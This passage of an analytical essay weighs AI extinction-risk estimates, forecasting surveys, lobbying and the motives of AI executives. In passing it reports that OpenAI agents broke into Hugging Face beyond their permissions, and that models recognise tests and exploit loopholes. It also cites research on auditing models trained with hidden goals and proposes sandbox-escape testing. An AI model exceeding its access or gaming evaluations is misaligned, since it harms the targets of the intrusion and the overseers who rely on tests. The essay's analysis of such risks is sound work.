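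The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, is measured and contains nothing that resembles science fiction, although Huang would call its chair, Bengio, a doomer. Published in February, before any of the summer's incidents, it concluded that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The experts disagreed widely on whether loss of control would ever happen.

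Some of the best arguments against expecting catastrophe come from researchers who, unlike Huang, do not sell AI chips. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who fear superintelligence confuse capability with power. An AI can excel at a task and still depend on people for money, access and authority, which they grant slowly and can withdraw. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would also do minor jobs badly, so few organisations would trust it with important ones. They want society to build defences that work even when some AI misbehaves, just as society already defends itself against human criminals.

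The July attack weakens one part of this argument. The agents broke into Hugging Face without being given access, and they did so because they were good at the task, not because they were too incompetent to be trusted. But ordinary defences detected the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and Hugging Face used AI to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on whether defenders will keep up when attackers improve twice as fast.

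Some researchers also question the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares research on whether AI schemes against people with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often did without proper controls and described animals in human terms. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies that put a model in a contrived situation and then describe its response as a plot. They accept that the risk deserves study but want better experiments. Their criticism applies less to an attack on a real company, though even there, words such as "rogue" suggest a rebellion, whereas OpenAI found that the model was trying too hard to pass a test.

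It would be much harder for AI to cause human extinction than a catastrophe that kills millions. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) concludes that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that the other two routes are conceivable but immensely difficult. The researchers couldn't rule extinction out, but an AI would have to aim at it, control important physical systems, deceive people for long enough to avoid detection and keep itself running once its human maintainers were dead.

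### Zero by 2030 and 10% within a decade

On CBS in September, Huang put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at zero. That same month, Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The two estimates cover different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Other well-known estimates also differ in the event they describe.

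| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, September 2026 | End of the world | By 2030 | 0% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton, as Klein put it to Huang | Collapse of society | Not stated | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
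| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | Median 0.02% |
| The same specialists | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | Median 0.0001% |
| The same superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. But he thinks current models are low-risk, so he probably places most of the danger in the later years. He and Huang may therefore disagree little about the risk by 2030, but a great deal about the risk by 2036. Huang's target on CBS seems to have been closer to Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because Coxon's warning is about what could happen rather than what will,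 it is false only if the chance is exactly zero.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 14.4%, much higher than the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The median rose to 10% when a different question mentioned humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, which shows that the answers depended heavily on wording.

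In the same survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave 2116 as the date for an even chance. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. This supports the lesson Huang draws from Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

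The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, spent months debating with specialists. Neither group changed the other's views much. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the specialists put it at one in 5,000. A one in 5,000 chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 1.6 million deaths on average, so treating it as zero would be a serious mistake, even though Huang could fairly say that both estimates round to zero.

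These numbers don't settle the question for 2026 either, because the forecasters made them before ChatGPT existed and underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scribner reports that Huang told Klein the doomers' "track record is literally horrible", but people who expected little from AI also have a poor record.

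### What the numbers rest on

An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no records of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to calculate the chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They add that there is no accepted theory from which to derive the probability either, whereas astronomers can derive the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's measured orbit. Estimates therefore rest on judgement. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

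Some people show how they reach their guess. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the route to catastrophe into six steps, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had already happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The last two columns of the table keep his method and three of his numbers, but change the three estimates that people dispute most.

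| Step | Carlsmith | A doubter | A more worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 80% |
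| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 0.6% | 28% |

Changing three opinions moves the answer from less than 1% to more than a quarter, and no experiment has yet shown which opinions are right. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. The method can't give a trustworthy number, but critics can use it to find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with Huang's zero or Hubinger's 10%.

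The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that none is coming. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, statisticians can usually be 95% confident that its chance in each trial is below about

3 / n

ChatGPT came out four years ago. If each year counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 75%, a limit nobody disputes. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Even this calculation overstates how reassuring the record is, because next year's models will be more capable than any that people have lived with safely.

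But ignorance is no reason to choose a high number either. "Nobody can rule it out" is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Someone who moves from "we can't prove it's safe" to "there is a 10% chance that everyone dies" has skipped every step in Carlsmith's table. The argument for warning before proof justifies looking into a danger early, but it can't be used to estimate how large the danger is.

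### How to meet Huang's standard

Huang told Klein that everyone should "be evidence based, be scientific". This is a reasonable request, provided it doesn't mean waiting for the disaster. Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by measuring how often each part fails and working out which combinations of failures would be fatal. In 1975 an American government study used this method to estimate one meltdown in about 20,000 years of reactor operation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came four years later, after only a few hundred years of operation across all American reactors. The study had probably put the risk much too low, but because it included its calculations, others could see which failures it had underrated and correct the estimate.

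AI companies could collect and publish similar evidence for each new model, showing how many times per million tasks agents try to exceed their permissions, with and without safeguards. If the rate kept falling as models became more capable, Huang's confidence in engineering would look justified. Hubinger's fears would become more credible if the rate rose, or if models learned to misbehave only when nobody was checking. OpenAI's comparison after the Hugging Face attack was a start, though it covered only one kind of test at one company.

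The tests also need to be checked, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by deliberately training a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its inner workings or training data, failed. Outside auditors will need much more than a customer's access to provide the assurance Huang wants from them. Dina reports that he expects the computing power labs use for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold, which would allow many more experiments of this kind.

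These experiments would show whether particular steps towards extinction were becoming more or less likely, and could do so while there was still time to act, though none would produce a precise probability of extinction.

Huang's own figure of zero doesn't meet his standard. He offered no data or calculation for it on CBS, and his usual arguments, that Hinton was wrong about radiologists and that many people are working on safety, support a low number at most. As Dina observes, the labs don't claim zero for themselves. They publish risk estimates and the thresholds at which they would take further precautions. An estimate of zero also conflicts with the open-mindedness Huang asks of others. In probability theory, anyone who starts at exactly zero and updates their beliefs consistently will stay there whatever evidence arrives, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

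On a generous reading, Huang meant that the end of the world by 2030 is too unlikely to worry about. Many researchers would agree, and the sceptical arguments from Princeton and RAND support that view. His position would be stronger if he said this and kept it separate from his July remark that the end of humanity is "complete nonsense", which set no time limit and for which he has given even less evidence. Hubinger's estimate also has no published calculation, so Huang is entitled to ask for one.

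Nvidia could supply some of the missing evidence. It claims that its new software could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and other people can check this by giving capable agents the same impossible tasks inside Nvidia's sandbox and counting how many get out.

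## Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Neither Huang's estimate of zero nor Hubinger's of 10% comes with a calculation, so many people decide which to believe by asking what each man stands to gain. Huang has encouraged them to ask this by saying that companies frighten people for commercial reasons. His critics can answer that few people have profited more from confidence in AI than he has.

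### What Huang says his rivals want

In July 2026 Huang told Allen that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him asking, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Ten days later he told CBS that the companies raising the alarm wanted relief from existing laws.

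Companies that sell security software gain from fear of hackers. But the attack on Hugging Face was real, and the disclosure embarrassed OpenAI. By Huang's reasoning, Nvidia also used a frightening problem to create demand when it released its own software for containing AI agents later that month. Its customers may still need the software, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

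### How a costly rule can protect a large company

Huang's July accusation describes regulatory capture. The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often seek regulation and design it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the 1930s, which suited the railways.

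A rule can help a large company that has to obey it, because many of the costs are fixed and take up a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. If an annual safety audit cost $10 million whatever the developer's size, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a lab with $20 billion a year and 25% at a start-up with $40 million.

The large lab may even make more money than before. Suppose that small developers only just break even, so the market price equals their costs. If a rule adds *s* to a small developer's cost per unit and *b* to the big lab's, the price has to rise by *s* for the small developers to survive, and the big lab's profit on each unit changes by

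s − b

If the rule costs small developers $2 per million tokens and the big lab 10 cents, the lab gains $1.90 on every million tokens, provided its customers keep buying. The lab gains only if the rule applies to all its competitors, because a cheap Chinese model outside the rule would hold the price down. Legislators can prevent this gain by exempting small developers, as New York did.

### Anthropic's draft bill

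Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices a draft bill that provides a test of Huang's accusations. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Under its main threshold, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

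Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each lab and its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

Anthropic's draft bill does not require expensive audits by licensed specialists, which the company could have asked for if it had wanted to keep start-ups out of the market. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would protect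 the public poorly, but a start-up could afford them.

The draft bill does more to protect labs from the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the bill, points out that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safety.

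The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To block the model behind it, officials would have had to convince a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

Hashim thinks some of the draft's provisions, including those on lab security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research, are better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, so that part of the draft is not unique to Anthropic.

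Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a version of the company's existing proposals, written for a few offices working on the subject. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's latest ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it is asking for. Mowshowitz has the better argument, because negotiations tend to start from the first draft. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic did promise changes within days, and the legislation Amodei proposed in November went further than the draft.

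The draft fits what Huang said on CBS better than what he told Allen. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict the development of frontier models than it is under existing law. That would be a kind of legal relief, although Huang was talking about antitrust and product liability. Safety advocates complained that the draft's rules were too weak, which fits badly with the idea that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to obtain strict rules.

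Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable after the company's fight with the Pentagon, but it is a strange priority for a company whose chief executive thinks AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

### What Nvidia gains from reassurance

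Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue. Nvidia therefore depends almost entirely on other companies continuing to build and fill data centres. Alarmed voters and legislators could make that harder.

Huang also has a large personal stake. When he resigned in November, he owned about 3.61% of a company worth $4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). That comes to roughly $144 billion, so a 1% fall in Nvidia's share price would cost him more than $1.4 billion. He keeps this interest after leaving the company unless he sells the shares.

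Nvidia also owns stakes in its customers. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that its shareholdings had grown fourteenfold in a year to $99 billion, about half of it in private companies, many of which buy its chips. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst's warning that Nvidia is now "double exposed". If the AI boom slowed, it could lose both chip sales and value on these investments.

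Nvidia's investments reportedly include up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put those figures to Huang in an interview recorded days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Huang replied, "When I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them," according to Patel's transcript, *Jensen Huang*. At the Goldman Sachs conference, Huang laughed off the complaint that Nvidia was paying customers to buy its own products, saying that Nvidia put in one and got a hundred back.

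These stakes complicate the case against Huang. If alarm were good marketing for Anthropic, Nvidia would profit from it as both a supplier and a shareholder, so Huang would have a reason to keep quiet. But Anthropic also runs its models on competing chips from Google and Amazon, and Huang told Patel that the growth of those chips was "100% Anthropic", so Anthropic's success also helps Nvidia's competitors.

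Huang's commercial interest is clearest in the argument over exports to China. Patel reminded him that Amodei had compared selling advanced chips there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy". If powerful AI can be a weapon, governments have a strong reason to restrict the chips that run it. Huang's denial that AI is that dangerous therefore also supports selling more chips.

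Huang also has arguments for exports besides that denial. He told Patel that China already has abundant energy, millions of its own chips and half of the world's AI developers, so it will build advanced AI anyway. He would rather those developers depended on American hardware. Patel objected that any extra computing power would still help China train and run models that can hack. Huang answered that any extra sale helps the American technology industry, and asked why policy should cause "one layer of the AI industry to lose an entire market" to benefit another. But export controls benefit Amodei, who supports them, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

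In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the proceeds. Axios counted the approval of some exports among the policy wins that coincided with Huang's friendship with the president. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

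According to the same filing, Nvidia had agreed by November to buy Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Huang had defended open models in July, partly on security grounds.

Nvidia's lobbying budget is small by comparison. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the company's in-house lobbyists disclosed spending $4.97 million in 2025. CBS News gave a total of $10.5 million, but Pritchard could not find $3.7 million of it in the filings. Nvidia is also setting up a political action committee, a fund that gives money to candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

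The labs spend heavily on lobbying too. Stan (2026) found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is an exaggeration because Anthropic lobbies for some regulation, though its draft shows how limited that regulation could be.

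Nvidia takes in $7.5 million about every nine minutes, so these sums are a poor measure of influence. Huang could speak to the president directly. Grantham-Philips (2026) writes in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* that Huang successfully lobbied for looser AI regulation and looser limits on chip sales to China.

### Meta's optimism and the critics of both sides

Meta began an advertising campaign on 23 July, the day Axios published Huang's remarks on extinction and jobs. Axios reports that Meta's video criticized people who say AI will leave humanity behind, and ended with the line "we're betting on people, and we like those odds." Meta did not specify the odds, which makes its reassurance as hard to check as a vague prediction of doom.

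Meta also had a product to promote. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was preparing a policy memo that Axios expected to support open models and emphasise free AI for consumers, which sets Meta apart from its competitors. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it can afford to give AI away if people spend more time on its services.

Some critics think that alarm and optimism both advertise AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue that people who promise a wonderful future and people who fear extinction both treat AI as immensely powerful and more or less inevitable, which helps the companies selling it. Meanwhile, they write, the public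 hears less about surveillance, biased decisions and badly paid workers who label data.

Warnings can plausibly serve as advertising, because a lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is very good. But the claim may be true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the public needed to know that, even if the news made OpenAI's models look impressive.

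The claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms has less support when applied to the public. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make readers less concerned about those harms. The warnings may still distract legislators, who have time for only a few bills. Anthropic's draft would not allow a model to be blocked for unfairly rejecting a million job applicants, because discrimination isn't on the list of qualifying risks. However, the draft would leave child-safety and some other state laws in place.

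### What a motive can show

Knowing that someone profits from a claim doesn't make the claim false. It affects how much a listener should learn from hearing that person make it. Probability theory gives a way to work this out:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, then hears someone say it is. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the speaker's interest can matter.

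| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains if people believe it | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Loses if people believe it | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The speaker who gains would make the same claim whether or not it was true, so the listener learns nothing from it and should keep their estimate at 10%. The speaker's motive is no reason to lower it to 5%. The speaker who loses rarely makes such a claim, but is ten times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. American courts apply a similar idea when they allow some second-hand statements that damage the person who made them, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

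The table applies only to claims that listeners can't check for themselves. Huang profits from optimism about jobs, but anyone can check his claims against payroll records or the number of radiologists. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is more trustworthy because Hugging Face published its own account.

People may also choose their work because of what they believe. Someone who expects AI to do enormous good is more likely to make a career of selling AI chips, and someone who fears it is more likely to found an AI safety company. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he explained why particular fears were excessive. An explanation can persuade people who distrust the speaker, since they can judge it for themselves.

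### Huang, Amodei, Bengio and Hinton

| Speaker | What he gains if people believe him | What he has said or done against his interest |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Chip sales, exports and a higher share price | Said labs should shut down if they can't contain their experiments |
| Amodei | Attention for Anthropic, influence over the rules, limits on Chinese competitors | Called his own product dangerous and delayed training the next model |
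| Bengio | Recruits and donations for LawZero | Admitted that he had played down the danger for years |
| Hinton | Public attention | Left Google and warned about his own life's work |

Huang's statement that there is no chance of doomsday by 2030 is weak evidence on its own, because a chip seller would say it whether or not it was true. His remark about shutting down labs deserves more attention because those labs buy his chips, although the remark was conditional. His support for outside auditors may be a concession that costs Nvidia nothing, because labs would need more chips for the extra testing he expects.

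Amodei's interests are mixed. His warnings could drive away customers and invite regulation, but they also make Anthropic's models sound powerful and help the company recruit people who care about safety. The delay is better evidence of his sincerity than the essays, because holding back the next model gives competitors time to catch up. The claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race deserves the most skepticism, because Amodei would have a strong incentive to believe it even if it were wrong.

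Bengio has no frontier model to sell, but LawZero needs staff and money, and it could recruit the researchers he urges to leave the labs. This gives more reason to doubt his career advice than his account of the risks. His admission about his own past makes him look worse, which is a reason to believe it.

Hinton seems to have the least to gain. A scientist who says his work could end civilisation also implies that it is very important, but Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and hardly needs the publicity. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, but it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate. His prediction about radiologists was wrong, even though he had no obvious stake in radiology either.

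Among people with no stake in selling chips or models, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament offer the best support for Huang's optimism. They thought extinction from AI was far less likely than the specialists did, though their forecasts are now old.
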